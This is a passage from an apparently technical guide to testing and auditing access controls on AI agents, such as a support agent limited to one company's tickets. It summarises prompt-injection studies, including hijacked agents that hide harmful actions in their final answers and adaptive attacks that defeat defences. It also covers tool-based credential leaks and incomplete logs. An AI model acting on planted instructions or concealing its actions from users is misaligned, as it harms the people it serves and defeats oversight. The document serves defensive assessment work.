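Tighter limits don't always make an agent less useful. Sharma and colleagues also tested AC4A, another system in which a model writes the policy. It would have allowed 46 of the 609 attacks, more than Progent, yet task completion fell from 85.6% to 50.5%. They then used the benchmark's solutions to write a policy that specified exact arguments. It allowed one of the 609 attacks and, on average, 91% of the calls a task required. Much of the loss of usefulness in these experiments therefore comes from policies that fit the task badly.

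Keeping the promise to company B should barely affect the support agent's work, since drafting a reply for company A never requires one of company B's tickets. Only a tighter limit, such as a token that covers ticket 4127 alone, might make its drafts worse.

### From a low rate to "never"

The experiments differ in who chose the limit and in how hard anyone tried to break it.

| Design | Who ran the test | Who chose the limit | What got through |
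|---|---|---|---|
| OBPE | Its designers | People | Two guessed email addresses in the main comparison |
| Task-based scoping | Its designer | A classifier, within fixed ceilings | No attacks tried |
| Progent | Its designers, then Sharma and colleagues | A model | 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks in the designers' test; 34 of 609 would have been allowed in the later one |
| AgentCap | Its designers | People | 0% to 8.63% of attacks |
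| Corvic Security Vault | Its vendor | People | None of 16 checks failed, but no model attacked |

The failure rates aren't directly comparable. OBPE's rate includes cases where protected data merely reached the model, while AgentCap's includes only attacks that achieved their goal. The attacks, models and amount of work put into each policy also differ.

A low attack success rate is informative only if the same attacks succeed without the restriction. Sharma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence, so a rate of zero with a defence would not have been evidence that the defence worked. The experiments on OBPE and AgentCap meet this condition, because many attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the restriction.

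A failure rate describes only the attempts tested. If the policy is fixed, a 1% failure rate means that 1% of those attempts got through a gap, and an attacker who knows the gap can use it repeatedly. Zero failures could mean that the policy has no gaps or that none of the attempts reached one.

Experiments are better than solvers or design reviews at finding false assumptions. A solver that examined OBPE's policy would not have found the fault in the test database, and a review of the broker's design might not have revealed that one service expected its key in the web address. The operator learns from each discovery which condition to repair or which request to add to F. Repeating the experiment after the repair can show that the known attack now fails, but showing that every forbidden request will fail requires evidence for the five conditions.

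An auditor can learn more from these experiments by asking for the refused calls as well as the success rate. For each refused call, the operator should show which rule caused the refusal and that the service carried out the same call under a broader credential, as in Hagverdiyev's experiment.

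## Tests an assessor can run and what a clean result shows

An assessor can test the support agent's limit in two ways. The first is to plant hostile text in a ticket, let the agent read it and watch what the agent does. The second is to use the agent's token, without involving the model, to ask the ticket system for one of company B's tickets.

### Hostile text and direct requests

Hostile text tests the control only if the model acts on it. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) gave agents 24 tasks from AgentDojo, planted instructions in the data, and ran each task with no access control and with each of two controls. GPT-6.1 Sol received the planted instructions in 141 of 144 sessions but never tried to carry them out, even without a control. Liu therefore calls the controls' interception rate for that model undefined, not 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved the attacker's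 goal in four sessions without a control. In sessions with a control, it made ten calls aimed at such goals, and the controls blocked all ten.

The vendor of either control could truthfully have reported that no attack succeeded against either model. Only the DeepSeek sessions tested the controls.

Direct requests avoid this problem, since the five conditions don't mention the agent's input. In another experiment, Liu used a script, with no model, to attempt 18 violations. All 18 succeeded on a set-up with no checks on execution. Eleven succeeded on a set-up with an ownership check, a content scanner and approval prompts that the operator always accepted. None succeeded against the two full controls, which also completed all 25 legitimate workflows.

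Testing the agent with hostile text is still worthwhile. It gives a rough idea of how often forbidden requests will reach the check, and it may lead the agent to a tool or route that nobody had listed. It can also reveal harm that an attacker could do with permitted requests, even though a direct test would record those requests as correctly allowed.

### The arithmetic of no failures

Suppose an assessor runs n hostile-text trials and sees no failure. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

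(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. When n is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 calls at that rate |
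|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

An agent that makes 100,000 calls a day could therefore fail 100 times a day after passing 3,000 trials. That figure assumes every call carries an attack like those in the trials. If only one call in a thousand does, the same failure rate gives one failure every ten days, which is still too many to promise that the agent never fails.

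The trials must also be able to detect a failure. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a result of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to agents, because a hijacked agent can give the user a normal-looking answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An assessor who read only the agents' answers would have missed most of these successful attacks.

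Every model in the competition failed, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, but the lower rate shows how little a short test can establish. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test, if the trials are independent.

### Why the bound lapses against an attacker

Trials are often less independent than they look. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research on two automated attack tools, which collected 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection. On a test of 40 tasks, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 tasks and the other copy in up to 11. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools repeatedly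 rewording a few tricks. If 3,000 trials only reword ten techniques, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, for which the bound is 26%.

Results don't carry over well between settings either. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate there. The same model did far worse on a graphical interface.

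The larger problem is that the bound applies to inputs drawn at random from the same source as the trials, while an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one wording in a billion works, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such tests can't prove a defence is robust, even when they fail to break it.

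Newer defences do better, but a gap remains between ready-made attacks and attacks that adapt. Help Net Security reports that fewer than 0.5% of ready-made attacks succeeded, on average, against agents trained with a 2026 method. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because they were known weak spots, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

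### A table of every permission

An assessor who sends requests directly can sometimes test every combination of role and operation instead of a sample. The *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, recommends making a table of which roles may use which operations, and sometimes on which data. A program then calls each operation with each role's token and compares the response with the table.

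Suppose the ticket system offers 40 operations, such as read, search, export, merge and delete. It holds three kinds of resource (tickets, drafts and billing records), and the assessor tests with companies A and B. That makes 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 cells. The ticket system should allow two of them and refuse 238:

| Operation | Tickets, A | Tickets, B | Drafts, A | Drafts, B | Billing, A | Billing, B |
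|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Save | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Delete | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The other 37 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A program can try all 240 cells in a few minutes, preferably on made-up records so that a mistake harms nobody. The records have to exist, because a request for a missing ticket fails no matter who sends it. For every operation that the ticket system supports on a resource, the assessor should confirm that the same request works with an administrator's token. The assessor should also check the data after each attempted change, since a service might return an error after making the change. Liu counts timeouts as inconclusive rather than as refusals. The two allowed cells matter too, because a ticket system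 that refused everything would pass the other 238.

One attempt per cell is normally enough. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes a test in which a client used an invented identity to try to join a session on CORAL, a system that lets agents communicate. The server accepted the client in all 50 trials, but the first acceptance was enough to establish the fault.

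The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the finished table, because the assessor hasn't taken a sample. If the ticket system's decision depends only on the operation, the kind of resource and the company, it is a function

decision = f(operation, kind, company),

and 240 attempts reveal every value of f for these two companies. Company A's ticket 4128 then gets the same treatment as ticket 4127. Company B can stand for every other customer only if the check treats all of them alike. The table can't show that the decision depends on nothing else, so somebody has to read the code of the check.

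*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that can reach one system through several interfaces. It lists 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which gives 60 routes, and reports exact counts instead of estimated rates. Its guarantees cover only the listed routes, and applying them to a real installation requires the separate assumption that the list matches it.

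### Where the table has gaps

A cell can contain infinitely many requests if an operation accepts free text. "Search company A's tickets" covers every possible search phrase, and a tool that opens files may accept any path. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a past flaw in MCP's reference file server. The server compared only the beginning of a path with the permitted folder, so it also opened neighbouring folders whose names began the same way, much as `tickets/A*` exposed company AB. Testing one ordinary path per cell would not have revealed this flaw.

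A solver or a code review can cover all the values for such arguments and for any rule with a wildcard. The assessor should also add boundary cases to the table, including a customer called AB, a name with a slash in it, a ticket merged from two companies and a ticket with no company.

New operations make the table out of date. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, and that almost all programs that connect to such servers enable new tools automatically. If an update adds a tool that deletes repositories, agents gain it without anyone's approval. A 41st operation in the ticket system would add six untested cells to the table. The test program should fetch the current list of operations on every run and report a failure if it differs from the table. OWASP blames most authorisation problems on features that developers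 add or change in later releases, and recommends running the tests for each new release.

The agent can also inherit permissions from its tools. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent that authenticates to an MCP server gains access to every tool there, and the tools can act with the server's own permissions. A table of requests made with the agent's token would not show the drafting tool reading billing data under its own account, so the assessor also has to call each tool and check its output for billing data.

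The same applies to other interfaces. In one of Zhu and Wang's comparisons, a guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result in 576 of 1,732 scenarios. If the ticket system has a web interface and an MCP server as well as its API, the table grows to 720 cells.

Finally, the assessor tries the table's requests one at a time, but some leaks take two. Huang and colleagues found that one tool on Anthropic's Git server could copy a file from outside the project into the project's storage. A second tool, which displays pending changes, then returned the file's contents. Anthropic has since fixed this. Trying every ordered pair from the support agent's table would take 57,600 attempts, but most are unnecessary. Refused requests and ticket reads should change nothing, so the assessor mainly has to check whether saving a draft can change who owns a ticket or what the token permits.

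### Invalid tokens and a stopped policy service

To test how the ticket system handles a bad token, the assessor should start from a request that normally succeeds, such as reading ticket 4127, and change one thing, for example by using an expired token. If the request were forbidden anyway, the system would refuse it even if its developers had forgotten to check the expiry time.

| Change to the permitted request | Expected result |
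|---|---|
| The token expired a minute ago | Refusal |
| An administrator has just revoked the token | Refusal within the delay that the operator states |
| The authorisation server issued the token for another service | Refusal |
| Someone has edited the `company` field without signing the token again | Refusal |
| A second program sends the request without a token, just after the agent's own call | Refusal |
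| The policy service is down, or too slow to answer | Refusal |

To test revocation, the assessor can revoke a token and then use it to repeat a request every ten seconds until the ticket system refuses the request. This measures how long a stolen token would keep working after being revoked.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that reuse a stored authorisation for any caller. The second program matters because a test from the agent's own machine would never expose this reuse.

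The assessor should test the policy service twice, once stopped and once slowed down, because a gateway might handle an immediate error correctly but allow the request when the policy check times out. The assessor should try a forbidden request as well as the permitted one, then restart the service and check that the ticket system hasn't carried out either of them late. Zhu and Wang treat the outcome as unknown when a service may have acted but no valid receipt comes back, and the assessor should do the same until the data show whether the service acted.

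### Testing the tests

A clean table could also come from a broken test program, perhaps one that counts every error as a refusal. To check for this, the assessor can run the table again on a copy of the system where someone has deliberately added permission to read company B's tickets. Exactly one cell should change from "refuse" to "allow". If the program still reports a clean result, its earlier results can't be trusted.

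Mutation testing alters a policy on purpose and checks whether the tests can tell it from the original. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), a test that can't tell them apart is less likely to find a real fault. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) plants one fault at a time. Some of these faults are extra rules for requests that no existing rule mentions, which test whether the default decision works.

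For the support agent, the assessor could deliberately add a permission for each of the 238 forbidden cells, one at a time, and run the whole table after each addition. This would take 57,120 requests, or about 19 minutes at 50 requests a second.

Faults in the code of the check are harder to catch than faults in the policy. Liu removed 16 mechanisms, one at a time, from copies of one of the controls. In nine cases, attacks from the main set that had failed before now succeeded. Narrower tests, each aimed at a single mechanism, exposed six of the seven removals that the main set missed. One of those six was the removal of the expiry check on approvals, which the main set presumably missed because none of its attacks used an expired approval. The seventh removal disabled only the audit log, which doesn't affect access.

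Catching planted faults gives confidence only about similar faults. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which presents a system for turning written requirements into access policies, tested its policy checker with planted faults and found a gap that had shipped unnoticed. After the repair, the checker caught about 99% of one set of structural faults, but only 73% to 75% of a second set based on a fault taxonomy. Zhu and Wang's software rejected all 24 faults planted in its description of the routes and all 720 planted in the step that interprets requests. Zhu and Wang point out that this doesn't establish that the description matches a real installation.

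### Looking for other credentials

Every entry in the permission table uses credential c, so the table can't show whether the agent has another one. To find out, the assessor can log in to the machine where the agent's program runs, using the program's account, and collect anything that looks like a key. Obvious places to start are environment variables, configuration files, logs, shared folders and the cloud platform's credential service.

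The agent's tools may be able to reach files that its own account can't. Huang and colleagues developed a test for this that uses decoys. They put a fake credential outside the area that a tool should need, then made three runs:

1. A malicious request without a sandbox, which should return the decoy if the tool is vulnerable.
2. An ordinary request inside a sandbox, which should work.
3. The malicious request inside the sandbox, which should no longer return the decoy.

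The first run shows that the attack works, so its failure in the third run is evidence that the sandbox blocks it. The second run rules out the possibility that the sandbox stops the attack only by breaking the tool. The researchers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, and in 144 of them a plain file path was enough. They could test only the servers they could install and run, so the count doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

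This method relies mainly on what a tool returns, so it could miss a tool that reads a key without returning it. The system in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by sending malicious requests to a tool in an isolated container while the operating system records the files the tool opens and the network connections it makes.

An assessor who finds a second credential, c′, should check what it permits. If Perm(c′) contains nothing in F, the argument still works once the operator extends it to cover c′ and shows that the other conditions hold for c′ too. Otherwise, somebody has to remove or narrow c′.

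The assessor can also start from the ticket system, asking its administrator to list every account, token and key that can read company B's tickets, then asking where each one is stored. The list is finite, and nobody has to guess what a stray key looks like. It won't reveal a forgotten copy of a listed key, so the assessor also needs to search the agent's machine. Even together, the two searches give less certainty than a full permission table. Planting a decoy key on the machine before searching it gives some idea of how good the search is.

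### A test plan

| Test | Condition it supports | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission table, sent with the agent's token | The policy excludes F, and the check enforces the policy | Free text, names that don't exist yet, sequences |
| Boundary cases, such as company AB and merged tickets | The same two | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Expired, revoked, altered and misdirected tokens | The check enforces the policy | Faults that need two changes at once |
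| Policy service stopped or slowed | The check enforces the policy | Other kinds of breakdown |
| Calls through every tool and interface, and attempts to connect from the agent's machine without the gateway | No route leads around the check | Tools and interfaces missing from the list |
| Search for keys, with decoys | The agent can use no credential but c | Keys that arrive later or look unusual |
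| Current permissions and operations compared with the last approved list | All the conditions stay true | Changes that someone made and reversed between runs |
| Planted faults | None directly, but they show whether the other tests work | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| Hostile text | None | Any attack that the testers didn't try |

The assessor should first plant a few faults to check that the tests can find them. The permission table and the token tests are quick enough to run at every release and after every change to the agent's permissions, even where an auditor could skip retesting the code under the PCAOB's benchmarking rule. Searching for keys takes longer, and the operator should repeat it whenever the agent gets a new tool or machine.

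## Records: whether the control stayed in force through the audit period

Suppose a developer investigating a fault widens the support agent's scope to every company's tickets at 14:00 on 12 March and restores it at 17:00. An auditor runs the whole test plan on 1 April, and every test passes. The ticket system refuses company B's tickets in April, as it did in February, so tests in those months can't reveal the change. A solver can't reveal it either, because it only proves properties of the policy text it receives. The April text doesn't show what the policy permitted on 12 March, so evidence about that afternoon has to come from records.

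### From every moment to a list of versions

Let Permₜ(c) be the set of requests that the credential permits at time t. For the other conditions to stay true throughout the period, it must at least be the case that

for every moment t in the period, Permₜ(c) ∩ F = ∅.

The policy changes only a few times in a month, so checking each version covers the whole month. Suppose the history shows that version 12 was in force until 14:00 on 12 March, version 13 until 17:00 that day, and version 14 for the rest of the month. Three solver runs would then cover all of March. They would find no counterexample for versions 12 and 14, but would return one of company B's tickets as a counterexample for version 13. The auditor needs the exact text of each version, the times at which it took effect, and some reason to believe that there was no fourth version.

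A token can remain valid after the policy it was issued under is replaced, just as it can after a revocation. A 15-minute token issued at 16:59 under version 13 may still work at 17:13, so the auditor should treat the broad scope as available until 17:15.

Several records help to reconstruct the period:

| Record | What it shows | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy versions | What the policy permitted, and when | Edits that someone made directly on the live system |
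| Grants issued | Each token's scope, company and expiry time | Long-lived keys that someone created before the period |
| Role changes | Who gained or lost the power to edit policies or issue tokens | Membership of groups that another system manages |
| Emergency access | When administrators bypassed normal approval, and what they changed | The time at which the emergency access ended |
| Decisions of the enforcement point | Which requests it allowed or refused, and under which rule | Requests that never reached it |
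| The ticket system's own access log | Which tickets each account read or changed | Operations that the developers chose not to log |

Besides the list of role changes in March, the auditor needs a snapshot of every role on 1 March. If someone gave a developer permission in January to edit the policy, that change won't be on the list.

The ticket system's code and data can change, just as the policy can, so the auditor also needs the release history of the ownership check and the history of each ticket's `company` field.

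### What the agent could do and what it did

Policy versions, grants, role changes and emergency access show what the agent could have done, while the enforcement point's decisions and the access log show what it did. If a complete access log for 12 March lists only company A's tickets, the agent leaked nothing from company B that day, which may be all company B cares about.

The claim about F is stronger than what the access log shows, because the log covers only the inputs that arrived. Between 14:00 and 17:00, a hidden instruction to fetch company B's tickets would have worked if the model had followed it. Perhaps no ticket contained such an instruction that afternoon, or the model ignored it. The operator can tell company B that the agent didn't read its tickets, but can't claim that the agent was unable to read them.

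### Fixing the claim before reading the records

With six kinds of record available, an operator could choose the ones that look best. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes specifying four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy that the agent must follow, and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
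4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no set of records could confirm or refute it.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that a covered action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the records show that they captured every covered action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

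These verdicts are stricter than a SOC 2 opinion, which can be unqualified despite an exception. Zhao borrows the structure of professional audits but leaves out sampling and materiality (the judgment of whether an error is large enough to matter).

### Two histories with the same records

Suppose the support agent's program keeps the only log, which lists 400 reads in March, all of company A's tickets. The log would be the same whether the agent made only those 400 reads or also read one of company B's tickets and the program didn't log it.

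A rule based only on this log must give both histories the same verdict. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong for one of them. A rule that is never wrong must therefore return "undecidable". Zhao proves this for any two histories that leave the same records, if the claim is true in one and false in the other.

The proof shows why refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the ticket system's log reliably shows that the agent read one of company B's tickets, every history that fits the records includes that read, and more logs can't change the verdict. To support the claim, the records must rule out every history that contains a violation, even one that nobody logged.

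Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its own log but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. Another team in the same company can count as independent if the audited party can't alter its records. The second assumption would be doubtful if one administrator controlled both the agent and the ticket system.

An independently written log of every action is one way to rule out unrecorded violations, and a scoped credential can provide another. If the auditor has good evidence that all five conditions held throughout March, they can conclude that the agent couldn't have read company B's tickets, whether or not its requests were logged. The claim would still be supported if the operator lost an hour of the access log. The auditor would instead need the records showing that the conditions held, and would have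 to check whether those records are complete.

### The email case

Zhao works through an example of a document agent whose operator claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

The rewritten claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before the agent sends such an email, the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant from the authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

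| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain | March claim undecidable |
| One email for which all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, with an approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| One email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in the server's log | March claim contradicted |
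| One email from an hour for which the server's log no longer exists | This email undecidable |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log, although the agent's log lists only three | This email undecidable |

The email with a chat confirmation contradicts the claim only if the authorisation server's log is complete, because the violation is the absence of a grant. If a storage migration has destroyed the log, the grant may have been issued, so it would be wrong to report a violation. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. The support agent's claim is easier to refute, because a read of company B's ticket is an event that a single reliable entry can prove.

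The configuration is such limited evidence here because it lets the agent email anyone. If the mail gateway itself had refused every email without a matching grant, evidence about that check could have supported the claim even for emails missing from the surviving logs. Zhao recommends adding such a check.

### An authentic log can be incomplete

The agent's log in the email case carries a valid signature and a hash chain, although one email from the agent's account is missing from it. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, then

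hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing log entry e₅ changes its hash, h₅, and every later hash. If an outside party has kept a copy of a later hash, called a checkpoint, anyone can detect the change. Without a checkpoint, whoever controls the log and its signing key can delete an entry, recompute the chain and sign it again.

Even a checkpoint can't show that the program failed to write an entry, because the chain still links the existing entries correctly and passes every check. Such a log has what auditors call integrity (nobody has altered the entries) but not completeness (every event has an entry). In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software omit or invent an entry in 28 runs. The software's own hash chain flagged none of these faults, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

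A vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" is therefore describing integrity at best. A buyer should ask which other system records the same events and who controls it.

### The support agent's claim in auditable form

The operator could rewrite its promise to company B like this:

> From 1 to 31 March 2026, no valid credential that the support agent could reach permitted a request in F, version 2, and the ticket system carried out no such request for the agent.

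Zhao uses "policy" to mean the promise itself, so the version number applies to F. Versions 12 to 14 of the authorisation server's policy are part of the evidence. Company B should approve the definition of F before the auditor opens any logs.

| Record | Writer | Who might be able to alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy versions, role changes and emergency access | Authorisation server | The operator's identity team |
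| Tokens issued | Authorisation server | The operator's identity team |
| Releases of the ownership check | Ticket system's vendor | The vendor |
| Requests allowed and refused | Ticket system | The vendor |
| Keys and connections on the agent's machine | Cloud platform | The operator's cloud administrators |
| Tool calls | Agent's program | The operator's developers |

The decision rule treats the claim's two parts separately. A single token that permitted a request in F contradicts the part about permissions, and a single forbidden request that the ticket system carried out for the agent contradicts the part about actions.

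To support the half about permissions, the auditor needs a clean solver result for every policy version, a token log that matches those versions, and evidence that the agent could not reach any other usable credential. To support the half about actions, the auditor needs either a complete access log with no forbidden request or evidence that all five conditions held throughout March. If a record needed for one half is missing and nothing contradicts that half, the verdict is "undecidable".

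If the agent received a token under version 13 on 12 March, the part of the promise about permissions is false, but the part about actions could still be true. Company B would want to know this, and a single verdict on the whole promise would hide it.

### Reconciling the two logs

The authorisation server and the ticket system each record part of the same event, so the auditor can compare their logs. A morning's entries might look like this:

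```text
Authorisation server
token   issued     expires    client            company
t-881   09:00:02   09:15:02   support-agent-a   A
t-882   09:15:01   09:30:01   support-agent-a   A

Ticket system
time       token   client            request           owner   result
09:03:11   t-881   support-agent-a   read 4127         A       allowed
09:04:40   t-881   support-agent-a   read 12           B       refused
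09:20:05   t-879   support-agent-a   read 4130         A       allowed
09:21:17   none    drafting-tool     read billing/77   A       allowed
```

The read of ticket 4127 matches a valid token. The refusal at 09:04 is good evidence that the check was working then, and it also shows that something led the agent to ask for company B's ticket.

The read at 09:20 needs an explanation, even though the ticket belongs to company A. If t-879 is not in the token log, the log may have lost an entry, another server may be issuing tokens, or the ticket system may accept forged ones. If it is there but had expired by 09:20, the expiry check failed. Any of these would cast doubt on one of the conditions, even though nobody read anything forbidden.

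In the last entry, the drafting tool reads a billing record through its own account. An auditor who selected only entries for `support-agent-a` would miss it. A better approach starts with the protected data. The auditor lists every successful read of company B's tickets and of billing records by *any* account, then finds out who or what made each request.

An auditor can miss a violation if a ticket's owner has changed or is blank. Staff may move a ticket to another company after a request, so the ticket system should record the owner at the time of each request. The auditor must also look for blank owners, because the SQL condition `owner <> 'A'` skips rows with no owner. The query should use `owner IS DISTINCT FROM 'A'` where the database supports it.

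Comparing tokens with logged reads works less well for finding reads that the log missed. A token with no logged read may have gone unused because the agent had nothing to do for 15 minutes, and a token that matches one logged read could also have served for ten unlogged ones. To check the log for gaps, the auditor can compare it with a gateway's count of requests, or send some known requests and look for them in the log. The strongest evidence would come from the ticket system's code. If the code writes the log entry before it returns a ticket, and refuses the request when that write fails, every successful read through that code leaves an entry.

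Current standards don't guarantee that a log contains enough detail for this work. According to Zhao, the IETF's AIMS draft requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields. These include the action the agent requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A log for the support agent could meet that minimum and still record only "read ticket", with no indication of which ticket.

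### Watching for drift

A drift alert can warn staff before the audit that the live settings differ from the approved ones. A simple version compares the two at regular intervals. If the comparison runs every h minutes, and a change starts at a random time and lasts d minutes, where d is less than h, the chance of detecting the change is d/h. An hourly comparison would certainly detect the three-hour change on 12 March, but would have a one-in-three chance of detecting a 20-minute change.

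Having the authorisation server send an alert for each change avoids this gap, provided that every way of making a change triggers the alert. Neither kind of alert prevents harm. A check that blocks the change before it takes effect supports the claim better, and the alert can then show whether someone bypassed the check.

Recording the policy version with each decision makes the audit easier. The record of every request the ticket system allowed between 14:00 and 17:00 on 12 March would include version number 13, so the auditor would learn of that version even if someone had deleted it from the policy history.

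*Towards ProofWeave* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that puts the attempted action, the control's decision and the policy then in force in one signed record. If the agent's final reply looks harmless, the record helps the auditor tell whether the agent never tried a harmful action, tried one and was blocked, or carried one out that left little trace in the reply. The auditor can also rerun the decision against the stored policy. When evidence is missing, the system reports "indeterminate" instead of a pass.

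Lupo and colleagues compare this with matching separate logs afterwards. In their example, 101 action records and 101 control records produce up to 10,201 pairs, while joining the records at the time leaves one. These figures are worst-case calculations, not measurements, and ordinary logs that share a request number would also avoid most of the matching. The prototype records the runs of a code-checking tool, not an access control. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't show that every event was reported or that every submitted statement is true, so it still needs an independent log for comparison.

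### When the evidence goes stale

The records may show that the vendor replaced release 5 of the ticket system with release 6 on 20 March. The assessor's test is still accurate for release 5, but it no longer describes the running system. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls evidence valid if it remains sound as evidence, for example because it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if its assumptions match present conditions.

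Shajari's proposal reduces an agent's authority automatically when the evidence behind it stops being valid or applicable. After the upgrade, the support agent might lose access to tickets until the permission table passes again. New evidence can restore its authority, but never above a ceiling that a person or organisation has set.

A counter, which Shajari calls an epoch, invalidates old approvals when an agent's authority is reduced. Suppose an agent gets approval for a trade during epoch 41 and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the counter moves to 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, it is rejected because its epoch number is out of date. A system that reacted only to policy edits might have let the order through, because nobody edited a policy.

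As with Noyan's department ceilings, the claim about F depends on the ceiling, not the adjustments below it. The adjustments help with the separate risk that the agent keeps running for weeks after the evidence for the ownership check no longer applies.

The system can respond only to changes it detects. If the vendor installs release 6 without telling anyone, the agent keeps its full authority. Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. In the tests, a local gateway rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. The tests didn't cover a change that happens while a real broker is processing an order.

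### A cryptographic proof for each authorisation

An auditor may also want to confirm that a request met the policy without seeing the confidential facts behind the decision. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each authorisation. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data that make it true. The public part of the statement would be

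x = (agent, hash of the request, hash of the context, policy version, one-time number, time).

The proof shows that the agent knows the secret behind its identity and that private data matching those hashes satisfy the policy. A proof for reading ticket 4127 therefore can't authorise reading ticket 4128. The gateway keeps a list of the one-time numbers it has accepted, so nobody can use the same proof twice.

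The proofs would be useful evidence for an audit period if each one named the policy version that applied, but the prototype's proofs don't yet do so. Their public statement contains the agent, a hash of the planned actions, the one-time number and the time, but also leaves out the context. Producing a proof took about 0.35 seconds and checking it about 0.31, including the time to start the program.

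Even in the full design, a valid proof would show that the gateway had grounds to authorise a request, but not that the same request then ran. If the policy contains the faulty rule `tickets/A*`, the agent can produce a valid proof that it may read company AB's ticket. The proofs also don't cover requests that bypassed the gateway, so the auditor still has to compare them with the ticket system's log.

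### The EU's logging duty

European law will require some operators to have logs, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim like the one to company B. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, and an ordinary help-desk agent probably isn't.

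The duty does not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

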